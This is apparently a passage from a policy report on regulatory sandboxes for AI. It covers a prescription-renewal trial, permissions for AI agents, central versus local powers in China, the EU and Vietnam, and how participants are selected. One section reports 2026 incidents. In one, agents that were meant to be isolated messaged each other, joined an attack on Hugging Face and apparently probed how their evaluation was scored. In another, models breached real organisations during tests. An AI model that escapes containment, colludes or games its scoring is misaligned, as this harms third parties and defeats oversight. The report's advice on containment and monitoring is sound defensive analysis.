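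A system can also agree with doctors at a high rate and still make serious errors. Legion's system must agree with doctors on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. The second threshold allows up to nine disagreements, so a system with a serious-error rate of 0.5 percent, or about five errors in 1,000 requests, could pass.

The State of Utah reported that, in early data from the Doctronic trial, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system was generally overcautious. An overcautious system tends to err by refusing renewals, which leaves patients without medication rather than with the wrong medication. The regulator should count mistaken refusals separately, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may also be harmed.

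### When the calculation fails

The chances of harming zero or five patients assume that one error doesn't make another more likely, which is often false for software. Suppose the 0.5 percent comes from a 1-in-200 chance that the system misreads the dose in every record. The average is still 20 errors, but 199 times out of 200 the trial would run without a serious error, and in the remaining case all 4,000 renewals would be wrong. If pharmacists still missed one in ten, 400 patients would come to harm. They might miss far more, because a pharmacy that relies on the same faulty drug database as the system would repeat the mistake.

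A daily cap on renewals helps more here than a cap on the total. If the system may issue only 50 renewals a day, and somebody would notice a general fault within three days, the fault would reach about 150 patients. The trial would then take 80 days. The daily cap does little against a fault whose effects take months to appear, such as repeatedly renewing a drug without asking for the blood tests that should go with it.

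The assumption also fails under deliberate misuse, because anyone who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system reported potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but this is a narrower conclusion than finding the system secure.

The calculation is no use when a single decision could cause a loss without an upper bound. A wrong renewal usually harms one patient, but an AI agent with full access to a hospital's network might delete every patient's records in one action. Multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by a loss of unknown size doesn't give a useful estimate, and cutting the trial from 4,000 decisions to 1,000 still leaves 1,000 decisions that could cause the loss. The authority therefore has to remove the agent's ability to cause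 it.

### Permissions for AI agents

A trial of an AI agent needs technical barriers as well as legal conditions, because an agent with a working password can use it even if the sandbox plan forbids doing so.

| Permission | A workable limit | What it still lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network access | Connections only to listed services | Harm through a listed service, including any onward connections it offers |
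| Tools | Reading the patient's record and issuing a renewal, nothing else | Misuse of a permitted tool, such as a renewal for the wrong patient |
| Accounts | A separate account with few rights, which expires with the trial | Anything those rights allow |
| Spending | A cap per payment and in total | Commitments that involve no immediate payment |
| Number of agents | A fixed number at once, with no unapproved channel between them | The same error in every copy |

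Something other than the agent should enforce each limit. An instruction to spend no more than €500 is weaker than a payment card with a €500 limit.

Giving a system access to more data can make a trial safer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the Doctronic trial should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. A system that can read the record may detect kidney disease that the patient forgot to mention, but a data breach would then expose more. The regulator can allow a system broad access to data and still strictly limit the actions it may take.

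Checking these permissions takes skills that a health regulator may not have. In *The Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) think a regulator can run a sandbox alone if it offers only legal guidance, but needs technical experts if it also offers testing.

### Fixing the model version

A developer may change its model during a trial, so the sandbox plan should specify the exact version of the model and the instructions, tools and reference data it uses. In a trial of prescription renewals, for example, a new drug database might change more decisions than a new model would.

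Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of its agreement, is looser. It provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and for using clinical outcomes in the AI's training. Any amendment to the proposal needs written approval from the director of the Utah office. But introducing a retrained model that follows the procedure already described in the proposal might not count as an amendment, so the company could arguably do it without approval.

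A stricter rule would require fresh approval after every material update. Deciding what counts as material is difficult because the company has an interest in calling its updates minor. The regulator could require the company to test the old and new versions on the same 500 stored cases, and treat the update as material if a doctor finds that any changed decision could have serious consequences. Once the regulator has approved the new version, a doctor would check its first renewals before they are issued, as at the start of the trial. Security fixes can't wait for this, so the company could install them at once and have a doctor check every renewal until the test results are in.

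A participant that rents its model from a developer can keep the version fixed only while the developer still offers that version. The participant and regulator should agree in advance what happens if the developer withdraws it, and the safest default is to pause the trial.

### Failures of isolation in 2026

The permissions protect people only if the technical barriers work, and in 2026 barriers failed at two leading developers. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

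Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). By November the European Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

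Neither case took place in a regulatory sandbox. Both involved tests of hacking ability, so they provide little evidence of how often a prescription assistant would get past its barriers. But they show that an authority shouldn't accept a participant's assurance that an agent is isolated. Independent specialists should test the barriers before the trial starts, using the tools the agent will actually have. The test environment should also contain as little as possible that would be dangerous if a barrier failed, so it should have no staff passwords or access to real bank accounts.

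The participant may not be the first to notice a failure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). A separate system that the agents can't alter should therefore record their outgoing connections.

METR also concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored. If a trial scores an agent on its performance, the scoring system should be out of the agent's reach too.

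### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers also restrict their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

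A developer's own restriction can apply in every country where people use the model, whereas a province's limits stop at its border. The developer can also build the restriction into the product, and usually knows the model better than any regulator. But the developer can loosen it alone. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced plans to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI may have good reasons, but a regulator that relied on the original restrictions would have no say in the change.

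A regulator's limits bind the participant until the regulator agrees to change them, though they may not bind the developer of the underlying model. If the developer also restricts the model, the regulator can use both sets of limits by naming the restricted version in the sandbox plan and treating any loosening of those restrictions as a material update. The prescription company would then need approval before moving to a less restricted version, even if the developer already offered one to everyone.

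### Special zones for AI

Some proposals would tie AI trials to a particular area. When the UK government asked for views on its AI Growth Lab in October 2025, it raised the possibility of place-based sandboxes to complement its AI Growth Zones, according to techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025). Growth Zones are areas where the government supports building data centres. Running a model in one does little to limit a trial, because the people affected may live anywhere.

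A place-based trial is more useful when the effects are physical. The government's examples for the Lab included robotics and planning, which both have such effects. A delivery robot uses particular pavements, and a planning decision concerns a particular plot of land. If one town hosts the robots, its council can adapt the crossings, prepare the ambulance service and see what happens when robots from several companies meet on the same street. It can also observe how the robots affect pedestrians, which a company's customer data would reveal little about. A similar town without robots provides a comparison.

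The disadvantage is that residents can't easily opt out. A patient in the Doctronic trial could ask for a human doctor at any point, but a pedestrian who wants to avoid a delivery robot has to stay off the street. This is a reason to keep the area small and to consult the people who live there, even if they will never be customers. Legal services, where the Growth Lab eventually started, raise few of these concerns, so a geographic limit would add little there.

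EU rules allow regional and local sandboxes in addition to national ones. But real-world testing in them should not affect other EU and national law on such tests, according to the preamble that Europalov reproduces. A region can therefore host a trial without becoming a zone with its own AI rules. A government that did want such a zone would have to define carefully who may benefit from its rules. Otherwise, a software company could rent an office there and serve the whole country under the relaxed rules. The exemption should depend on where the system acts and whom it affects, not on the company's address.

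## Dividing powers between central and local authorities

The prescription trial takes place in one region, but the signature rule may be national law. The region's health department knows the 20 clinics. The ministry is responsible for the rule, and for every other region that might want to copy the trial. Between them they have at least eight powers to share out:

1. writing the common rules for all trials
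2. choosing the sites
3. admitting participants
4. granting waivers
5. supervising the trial
6. stopping it
7. evaluating the results
8. extending what worked to other places

Who can waive a rule depends largely on who made it, so a regional authority can't waive a national rule requiring signatures unless national law allows it to. The other powers are easier to divide, and two authorities can share one. For example, a ministry might write the admission criteria and leave the regional authority to apply them.

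China has the longest record of trying out reforms in selected places, and researchers have closely studied how its central and local governments divide the work. These policy pilots are better evidence about which level of government should choose and extend trials than about which should admit companies to a sandbox.

### Experimentation under hierarchy in China

Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist at Trier University, calls China's method "experimentation under hierarchy". Heilmann (2008), in *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, defines it as a process that "legitimizes local initiative while maintaining ultimate hierarchical control". Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, describes how the levels of government interact, and his account can be put as four steps:

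1. A local government tries something new, sometimes without approval. It justifies the attempt as a way to meet a priority that national leaders have announced in a speech or a development plan. A mayor whose city is short of doctors might let software renew prescriptions and cite a national target for shorter waiting times.
2. A higher official backs the attempt. A patron in the provincial government could protect the mayor from a ministry that objects. Without such support, local initiatives rarely get far.
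3. Higher levels select model cases. They look at what several places have tried, hold up the useful results as examples and may stop the rest.
4. The model spreads from a few places to the whole country. The Chinese Communists' phrase for this, which dates from their revolutionary years, is "from point to surface". Other cities adapt the model to their own conditions, and the central government may eventually turn it into national policy.

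Central leaders therefore don't have to think of the solution themselves. They set the goals and control which solutions survive and spread. Local officials know this when they start, so Heilmann describes even the boldest of them as working under a "shadow of hierarchy".

In practice, the process is much less tidy than the four steps suggest. When China reformed its state-owned companies, policymakers did not agree on the final goal or the means. They ran pilots through the 1990s while the companies' debts grew, and many of the pilots seemed to fail. But officials learned from them what reform would cost and where the risks lay. Larger reforms followed when outside events forced a decision, as the Asian financial crisis did in 1997 and 1998. By then the government had a stock of tested ideas. Heilmann concedes that the long delay was arguably wasteful in purely economic terms.

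Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, finds that pilots in China promoted growth in sectors where political elites could profit from new private and international business. They largely failed to provide social goods, which would have needed active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government. A trial of medical AI has both a commercial and a social side, and the host city gains more from attracting the company than from finding the system's errors. If Heilmann's finding applies to such trials, the host city should not be the only supervisor.

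### Evidence from 3.7 million documents

Heilmann doesn't say how often policies travel this route. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) set out to measure it in *Laboratories of Autocracy*. They collected about 3.45 million policy documents from central, provincial and prefectural governments, and added the yearly work reports in which prefectures list the policies they have carried out. (A prefecture is the tier below a province, usually a city and its surroundings, and China has 333 of them.) From these texts they identified 115,679 distinct policies in force between 2004 and 2020. For each one, they established which government mentioned it first and which took it up later. A policy that appears in a city's documents before it appears in a central directive counts as a local idea that the centre adopted.

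By this measure, 82 percent of the policies that local governments carried out began locally. Of those, 74 percent spread only between local governments, without any explicit action by the centre. The central government therefore never openly took part in about 61 percent of all policies (82 percent × 74 percent). In a later summary under the same title, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) round the local share to 80 percent and report that nearly a quarter of the local ideas became national pilots or directives.

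The central government can veto a local policy, endorse wider trials of it, or make it a national directive. This fits Heilmann's account well, but most local ideas never reached that stage. They spread to other localities or stayed where they were, so his model seems to describe how a minority of ideas became national policy. However, the documents may understate the centre's influence, since they can't record ideas that mayors dropped because they expected a veto.

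Luo and colleagues found that differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation in China as differences between localities. They could separate the two effects because China regularly moves its officials between cities. When the official who had started a policy left, adoption by other places immediately slowed by about 40 percent. A policy's quality doesn't change on the day that official leaves, so some of its earlier spread must have happened because the official promoted it. An AI trial could lose support in the same way if the official behind it moves on before the exit report is ready.

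### After central control tightened

From 2013, China's local governments followed central policy more closely. *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that central policies made up about 30 percent of local policy portfolios before that year and over 40 percent after it. The average central directive reached nearly three times as many prefectures as before, and local governments became twice as likely to copy its wording instead of adapting it. VoxChina's *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, which covers a separate study, reports that cities also began to follow their provinces more closely around 2013 when choosing which industries to support.

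Luo and colleagues trace much of the change to how officials were promoted. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average had about 8 percent better promotion prospects. That advantage then disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained a similar one.

The researchers tested whether this did any damage by comparing industrial policies with the local economies they applied to. Top-down policies were 18 to 22 percent less well matched to local industry and private investment. For example, central orders produced wind farms in provinces with little wind. The researchers then compared industries within the same prefecture and year, so that a local recession or a change of leader would affect both sides, and found that policies worked better in industries that suited the place. They estimate that the poorer match lost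 ¥400 billion in output, ¥32 billion in exports and about 750 patents a year, and conclude that the losses from centralisation were more than four times the gains.

The working paper describes that ratio as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it weighs only two effects: central control makes policies fit local conditions less well, but helps them spread. Luo and colleagues offer only suggestive evidence on national security, economies of scale and harm that crosses regional borders. These may be the main reasons to centralise control of advanced AI, so the study supports leaving the choice of uses to local authorities more strongly than leaving safety to them.

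Researchers disagree about whether policy experimentation in China has declined. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which examines two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, argues that experimentation has become an obligation rather than a choice, and has not necessarily declined. *Institutionalized trial and error* likewise finds that pilots under the newer, more formal rules keep much of the older model. Both views are compatible with the figures, because a city can run as many pilots as before while Beijing chooses more of the topics.

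### AI pilot bases and pilot zones

China's current AI programme looks like that newer kind of experimentation. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) counts more than 30 national AI application pilot bases, where companies try out AI in a particular industry and turn the results into standards. The national planning agency names the priorities, which include mining, work at height and disaster response, and the bases then specialise. In Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is building a base for industrial software, with 20 demonstration projects for others to copy. Reuters' *China launches national AI pilot base for steel industry* reports that a base in Nanjing will build datasets, models and testing platforms for steel.

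China also has national pilot zones for applying AI in industry. Global Times' *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* reports on an August 2026 industry ministry circular, under which each province that hosts a zone should have at least 100 companies in its pool of AI service providers by the end of 2027. The circular requires all regions to survey the providers in their area and encourages regions with the means to help providers expand abroad.

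Local governments can still choose what to specialise in. Chongqing's plan favours robots and industry-specific agents, and Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* reports that Anhui concentrates on chips and Hubei on optoelectronics. Both articles come from state media, which have an interest in presenting the pattern as well coordinated.

None of these reports mentions a power for a base or zone to lift a rule. Luo and colleagues explain that a local government's policy documents bind only its own area and can't override a directive from a higher level. A base in Nanjing therefore presumably could not exempt a steelworks from a national safety rule on its own authority, which makes it closer to a shared test facility than to a regulatory sandbox.

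### The EU's layers

The EU starts from the opposite end, with a common law that 27 member states have to apply. Article 58 of the AI Act told the Commission to write common rules for sandboxes so that practice would not fragment. The text on the European Commission's *Article 58* page, which predates the amendments of July 2026, also told it to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible. The Commission's answer is Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. Its preamble, as Europalov reproduces it, describes several layers:

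- **National.** Every member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, and any provider covered by the Act may apply.
- **Joint.** Several states can meet this duty together if their sandbox gives each of them the same coverage as a national one. They need a framework agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding.
- **Regional or local.** A region or city may have a sandbox in addition to the national one.
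- **Sectoral.** A sandbox for one sector, such as health, may exist at any of these levels.
- **European.** The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may run its own sandbox. The European Data Protection Supervisor may open another for the EU institutions' systems.

The AI Office's sandbox matters most for advanced AI. It is meant for systems the Office itself supervises, chiefly those where one company built both the general-purpose model and the product on top of it. A developer that offered its own model as a prescription assistant might apply there. If the company in the prescription trial rents its model from another developer, it would normally apply to a national sandbox, whose authority might have no direct dealings with that developer.

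When the Commission first proposed this sandbox, the law firm CMS reported that it would operate from 2028. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation's preamble attributes part of the heavy compliance burden to member states' delays in setting up their authorities, and warns against supervisors interpreting the same law differently.

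National authorities make most of the daily decisions. They admit participants under common criteria, agree the sandbox plan, set the safeguards for real-world tests and may extend a trial. The Act also lets them suspend testing. They must involve data protection authorities when a trial uses personal data. The Commission and the European AI Board, in which every member state has a representative, evaluate the sandboxes and may hand that task to an independent body.

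The Board also writes the templates, and central control over their use grew while the regulation was being drafted. Under the December 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), national authorities were only to "take into account" the Board's templates. Under the final preamble, authorities should apply the templates and may adjust them only where a particular project makes that strictly necessary. A preamble guides how a regulation is read but doesn't itself create duties. Even so, an authority that writes its own forms will now have to explain why.

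Common templates make mutual recognition more practical. Article 58 requires that participation in one member state's sandbox have the same legal effects throughout the Union. If the prescription company finishes a trial in Spain, an Italian authority should not dismiss the Spanish exit report because it is foreign. The authority also needs to be able to read the report, so the preamble suggests publishing in a language that many providers in other countries understand. Recognition applies only under the AI Act. If Italian medical law requires a doctor's signature, that requirement still applies after a successful trial in Spain.

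The timetable is tight because the regulation appeared less than nine months before the new deadline, although the preamble encourages states to start pilot projects before they formally name their authorities. Marcelin notes that the Commission also has to build a single website with information on all the sandboxes.

### The Council Recommendation

Another initiative concerns national rules such as the signature requirement. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes, alongside a European Innovation Act. According to the press release in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), the Recommendation offers a common framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The Commission argues that the lack of a common approach creates fragmentation and uncertainty.

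Such a Recommendation isn't binding, so it moves none of the eight powers to Brussels. A government could follow its principles when designing the prescription trial, or ignore them. Divissenko nevertheless sees the proposal as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, not just as administrative coordination. Whether it simplifies regulation depends on what happens after the trials. If ten countries test the same kind of rule and publish their findings, legislators will have good reason to revise it, but they won't be obliged to.

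### Vietnam's certificates

Vietnam puts most of the powers into a single certificate. An organisation that wants to test a domestic generative AI model applies for it under Decree 142/2026, in force since 1 May. An official of the science ministry told Việt Nam News that, depending on the case, the issuing authority may be a provincial People's Committee (the province's executive), the Ministry of Public Security or another ministry.

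The certificate sets the trial's area, duration, scale and exemptions, as well as technical requirements, duties to protect data and manage risks, and arrangements for reporting and monitoring. It also states when the authority may suspend or end the trial. A province that issues a certificate therefore settles in a single decision the site, the participant, the exemptions and the conditions for stopping. The national government still controls the framework. Its decree sets who may apply, how long the authority has to decide and what every certificate must contain, and a national law on science and innovation governs liability.

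Dealing with one authority is convenient for the company, which can read all its limits in one place. But the province that writes the exemption also hopes to attract the company, so unless a second authority has to agree, nobody with a different interest examines the terms before the trial begins. A trial across two provinces would presumably need either a ministry to authorize it or two certificates, which could differ.

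### The three arrangements compared

| Power | China: policy pilots | EU: AI Act sandboxes | Vietnam: AI trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rules | Centre sets goals; local governments often fill in the details | Commission; the Board writes templates | National government, by law and decree |
| Sites | Local government volunteers, or a higher level picks it | Member state, alone or with others | Issuing authority, in the certificate |
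| Admission | Rarely arises; a pilot usually covers everyone in the place | National authority, under common criteria | Province, ministry or Ministry of Public Security |
| Waivers | Higher levels tolerate or approve a departure from policy | No general exemption from the Act | Issuing authority, in the certificate |
| Supervision | Local government, with higher levels watching | National authority, with data protection authorities | On terms set in the certificate |
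| Stopping | Higher levels can veto | National authority | On grounds set in the certificate |
| Evaluation | Higher levels judge which results are useful | National authority for each trial; Board and Commission for the sandboxes | Participant reports as the certificate requires |
| Extension to other places | Other localities copy; centre can make it national | Other states recognise participation; only legislators can change the Act | Separate decision; the certificate gives no right to deploy |

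### The case for local choice

Local authorities know things a ministry can't easily find out. For example, a regional health department knows which clinics are short of doctors, which pharmacies share a drug database and which patients have no computer at home. The Chinese figures on industrial policy are the best evidence that local knowledge affects results, though choosing an industry to subsidise differs from judging a medical product.

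Local choice also produces variety. Suppose any one way of organising the pharmacist's check has a 30 percent chance of failing. If the ministry imposes one design on four regions, there is a 30 percent chance that the check fails in all of them. If each region picks its own design and the designs fail independently, the chance that all four fail is about 0.8 percent (0.3 to the fourth power). The average number of regions with a failed check is 1.2 in both cases, but with local choice the country will almost certainly have at least one working design to copy.

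This gain shrinks if the four regions only appear to differ. They might all rent the same underlying model, and then one fault would defeat all their designs at once. Differences in how clinics and pharmacists use the system therefore matter more than differences in which company supplies it.

The harm from a local mistake also tends to stay within the region that made it. If one region gives pharmacists too little time to check prescription renewals, patients elsewhere are unaffected. This is true of working methods and of physical systems such as delivery robots, but less so of faults in software that every region runs.

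### The case for central choice

Results from different regions are useful only if somebody can compare them. If one region counted an error whenever a doctor disagreed with the system, and another only when a patient was harmed, nobody could tell from their error rates which region did better.

Common definitions also let the central authority combine small trials into a large one. If one region runs 4,000 renewals, it has a 67 percent chance of seeing no case of the fatal error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals. If five regions each run 4,000 renewals of the same version, their combined 20,000 decisions reduce that chance to about 14 percent. A single region would need a trial five times as large to get the same evidence.

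Some effects of a trial cross regional borders regardless of its limits. An agent with a security weakness can damage computers in a region that never agreed to host it, and the host region has little reason to consider that damage. Companies may also choose the host region they expect to be least strict. A central authority is responsible for all the regions, so it has more reason to consider harm outside the host region.

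Few regions employ specialists who can test whether an AI agent can exceed its permissions. The EU's joint sandboxes allow several countries to share a team of these specialists. Under the Commission's 2025 draft, authorities would have to publish useful testing tools and benchmarks from their sandboxes on the common website, so that others don't have to build their own.

Local governments may be reluctant to learn from each other. Luo and colleagues find that Chinese cities copy less from cities whose leaders compete with theirs for the same promotions, because copying a policy successfully would improve the rival's record. Their example is car licence plates, which Shanghai auctions and Beijing distributes by lottery. A central directive removes this obstacle because no rival gets the credit. Regions that compete for AI companies could be just as slow to adopt a neighbour's better safeguards.

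Central control doesn't guarantee good choices, however. *Policy Experimentation in China* found that more than 80 percent of Chinese policy pilots went to better-off places, partly because the incentives of different levels of government were misaligned.

### A division for the prescription trial

The arguments for central and local control concern different powers, so a government can divide those powers between the two levels. In the prescription trial, the ministry could define what counts as a serious error, waive the signature rule and have one expert team test the model for all regions. The region could choose the clinics, decide how pharmacists carry out their checks and add safeguards its patients need. It could not drop the ministry's definitions or raise the limit on renewals.

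The region is well suited to daily supervision because it can visit a clinic the same afternoon. It should report every serious incident to the ministry, because another region may be using the same version of the model. The ministry would then be the first to see when seemingly isolated errors have a common cause.

The ministry and the region should each be able to stop the trial without the other's consent. A late stop may leave more patients with the wrong tablets, whereas after an unnecessary one doctors just sign renewals again for a few days. Restarting should require both to agree. Otherwise a region could resume after the ministry had found a fault elsewhere, or the ministry could overrule a region whose clinics were struggling.

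Neither the region nor the ministry is the ideal judge of the results, because the region may have promised its voters a success and the ministry may have staked its reputation on the programme. An independent evaluator, which the EU rules allow for sandboxes as a whole, could assess the trial against measures the ministry set beforehand. The decision to extend would then return to whoever can change the signature rule nationwide, usually parliament or the ministry.

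## Selecting and approving participants

Spain's AI sandbox received far more applications than it accepted, and the health regulator in the prescription example will face a similar choice if it opens its trials to more companies. Suppose 30 companies apply for 12 places, including the one with the prescription system. Those admitted gain a head start over their rivals. The choice of participants also determines what the regulator can learn, since it can investigate only the questions that those participants raise.

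### From the call to the signed terms

An orderly admission has seven steps:

1. The authority publishes a call with the question it wants to answer, the number of places, the criteria and their weights, and the terms that participants must accept.
2. It checks whether each applicant is eligible. These are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system is already on the market.
3. It scores the eligible applications. Two assessors should score each one separately before they compare notes.
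4. It consults the other regulators concerned. For the prescription system, these would include the data protection authority and the bodies that oversee medicines and pharmacists.
5. It decides, and gives every applicant its reasons.
6. Unsuccessful applicants may appeal.
7. Successful applicants sign the terms and agree a sandbox plan with the authority.

EU rules cover most of these steps. According to the preamble of the November 2026 regulation, which Europalov reproduces, the terms should be clear as early as possible and the same for everyone, and participants must agree to them before they enter. A company that learned only after its selection that it had to open its records might withdraw and leave a place empty. Such terms could also cover the topics in the Council Recommendation of December 2026, which The Brussels Times lists as liability, intellectual property, confidential information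 and a strategy for bringing the product to market after the trial.

The preamble also involves regulators other than the data protection authority when a project raises questions within their remit. It describes this as part of running the sandbox, but the authority should consult them before it admits anyone. If the pharmacists' regulator objects only after admission, the company may have spent months preparing for a trial that cannot start.

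The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (December 2025) gives the authority three months to tell applicants the outcome, the same deadline as in the AI Act of 2024.

An applicant can appeal against being found ineligible or against the result of the selection. The draft left the procedure to national law. The adopted preamble adds that the applicant has a right to a hearing and to see its own file, and that the authority must give reasons. Suppose the prescription company already sells software that advises doctors, and the authority rejects its application because the system is already on the market. The company could argue that issuing renewals without a doctor is a substantial change. If it wins after the trials have begun, the decision will help it little unless the authority has kept a place free or guarantees one in the next round.

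### The EU's criteria

Applicants must first meet the eligibility rules, including that their system is new to the market or substantially changed. According to newmoney, a company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union who agrees in writing to take responsibility for compliance.

Eligible applicants then compete on five criteria. All five appeared in the draft, and the adopted preamble explains how authorities should apply them.

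| Criterion | What the authority considers | How the prescription company might answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need for the sandbox | Legal requirements that are unclear or hard to meet, or the lack of a place to test | It doesn't know what human oversight the AI Act demands if no doctor signs |
| Potential for learning | What the authority will find out about the sector and the technology, and whether other companies can use the answers | Several companies want to automate routine prescriptions |
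| Public interest | Benefits to society, to the sector and to competitiveness | Patients wait less for their tablets |
| Maturity | Whether the proposal is advanced enough, given the authority's capacity | The system has passed tests on old records, and 20 clinics are willing to take part |
| Innovative character | New technology, a new use of existing technology, or a new way to comply with the law or improve safety | It applies an existing model to a new task |

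The draft gives these criteria no weights, and the adopted preamble mentions none, yet weights can decide the result. For example, assessors might give the prescription company 5 points for need, 4 for learning, 4 for public interest, 2 for maturity and 3 for innovation, a total of 18. A large maker of clinic software might get 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3 in the same order, a total of 17. If maturity counts double, the large company wins by 22 to 20. An official who sets the weights after reading the applications can therefore choose the winner without changing any scores.

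Adding up points also lets a company offset a low score on need with a high score on maturity. Applicants should instead have to meet a minimum score on need, because a mature product with no open legal question has no reason to be in a regulatory sandbox.

An authority may add its own criteria if they are reasonable, proportionate and justified by the sandbox's aims or by national priorities. This flexibility makes it harder for member states to coordinate. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names coordination between member states as one of three challenges for the scheme, alongside capacity and attractiveness to providers. For example, if Ireland rejected a company that Portugal accepted, on criteria that only one of them uses, the company could reasonably question the purpose of the common rules.

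The criteria also do not specify which AI systems belong in a sandbox. In a policy brief for FARI, a Brussels AI institute, Genicot (2025) points out that the Act admits any provider who meets the criteria, although one of the main aims is to help providers with their legal obligations. Makers of simple, low-risk systems are eligible, but they have few obligations under the Act and so should normally score poorly on need.

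### Priority for small firms

Small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, get priority because they have fewer people to work out what the law requires. They must still meet the eligibility and selection criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. If the AI Office opens its own sandbox, it should extend the priority to small mid-caps, companies somewhat above the usual size limit.

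The preamble does not explain how priority works when places run out. Suppose 20 applicants meet the standard for 12 places, and 13 of the 20 are small firms. If small firms always go first, they take all 12 places. If priority only breaks ties, it may have no effect. One workable compromise is to reserve some of the places, say eight, for small firms that meet the standard and award the rest by score.

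Filling a sandbox with start-ups is unattractive for advanced AI. Large companies develop most of the strongest general-purpose models, so regulators might be able to examine those models only through products built on top of them. This would affect the AI Office's sandbox most, since few small firms build both a general-purpose model and the product on top of it.

### The data protection supervisor's comments

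The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. Its sharpest criticism concerned the fourth criterion, which then read "maturity and economic viability". It warned that national authorities might find economic viability complex or even impossible to assess, and the AI Act contains no such test. The EDPS wanted the Commission to add objective measures if it kept the criterion.

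The adopted preamble mentions only maturity, so the Commission has probably dropped economic viability. But the draft used that phrase in an article, not in its preamble, so the adopted articles may still include it. Dropping it would be sensible, because a health regulator has no particular skill in predicting sales and a trial can be instructive even if the company later fails.

The EDPS also wanted authorities to score a project's aims and planned activities. Under the draft, the authority and the company settle these in the sandbox plan, after selection, and the EDPS feared that the authority might only then discover that the project didn't fit its priorities or resources. The adopted preamble doesn't list aims as a separate criterion, but this makes little difference, since an authority can hardly judge need or learning without knowing what the company intends to do.

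Third, the EDPS asked for the need to involve other regulators to be a selection criterion. The preamble doesn't include this criterion, but it now provides for bodies that protect fundamental rights to take part, whereas the draft's preamble mentioned only data protection authorities. This may be better than what the EDPS asked for, because an authority short of staff could have used the criterion to mark down projects that needed several regulators, which are often the ones with the hardest legal questions.

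The EDPS proposed sandboxes for particular technologies as well as for sectors, because some faults have the same cause in every sector. This was the suggestion most relevant to advanced AI, but the Commission did not adopt it, at least in the preamble. A language model may invent a court ruling in one trial and a drug interaction in another, and two sectoral regulators who each see only one of these errors might both miss the common cause. The preamble lets authorities focus on several sectors for a period, so an authority could perhaps get a similar result by inviting AI agents from law, health and finance into the same round.

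The EDPS asked for clarification that EU institutions could appeal if it rejected their applications to its own sandbox. The adopted preamble appears to provide this, since it refers to appeals under "Union or national legislation", whereas the draft article mentioned only national law.

### How close to the market?

For its fintech sandbox, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority asks whether the innovation is genuine, whether consumers will benefit, whether the firm needs the sandbox and whether it is ready to test. The first three resemble the EU's criteria for innovation, public interest and need. None of the four covers potential for learning, so a firm can pass them all even if the regulator would learn nothing new from its product.

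Products in Dubai's AI Sandbox must be ones that could produce evidence for policy, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Dubai Future Foundation Launches AI Sandbox*. They must also be ready for commercialisation and be at least a "minimum viable product", a first version good enough for early customers. The programme accepts both start-ups and established technology companies, in fields from education to tourism.

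The EU is less strict about readiness, and its authorities may accept proposals at different stages if they have the capacity to support them. This suits an advisory sandbox, because advice is most useful while the company can still change its design easily. If the prescription company learns at the sketch stage that doctors must be able to see why the system proposed a renewal, it can build that in.

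A trial with a waiver should use a rule closer to Dubai's. Nobody should expose patients to a system that its developer expects to rebuild next month, and the results would be of little use in judging the version that eventually goes on sale. But readiness for sale is weak evidence of safety, because a product can have paying customers elsewhere without anyone having tested what happens without a doctor's signature.

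The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, recommends giving priority to highly novel systems to maximise learning. That is right if the regulator wants to see a new technology early. But if 300 clinics are about to buy much the same AI assistant, the regulator may learn more of practical use from an ordinary version of it than from an ingenious product that nobody else will build. The EU's learning criterion allows for this choice because it includes how far the answers will help the rest of the sector.

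### Additional checks for advanced AI

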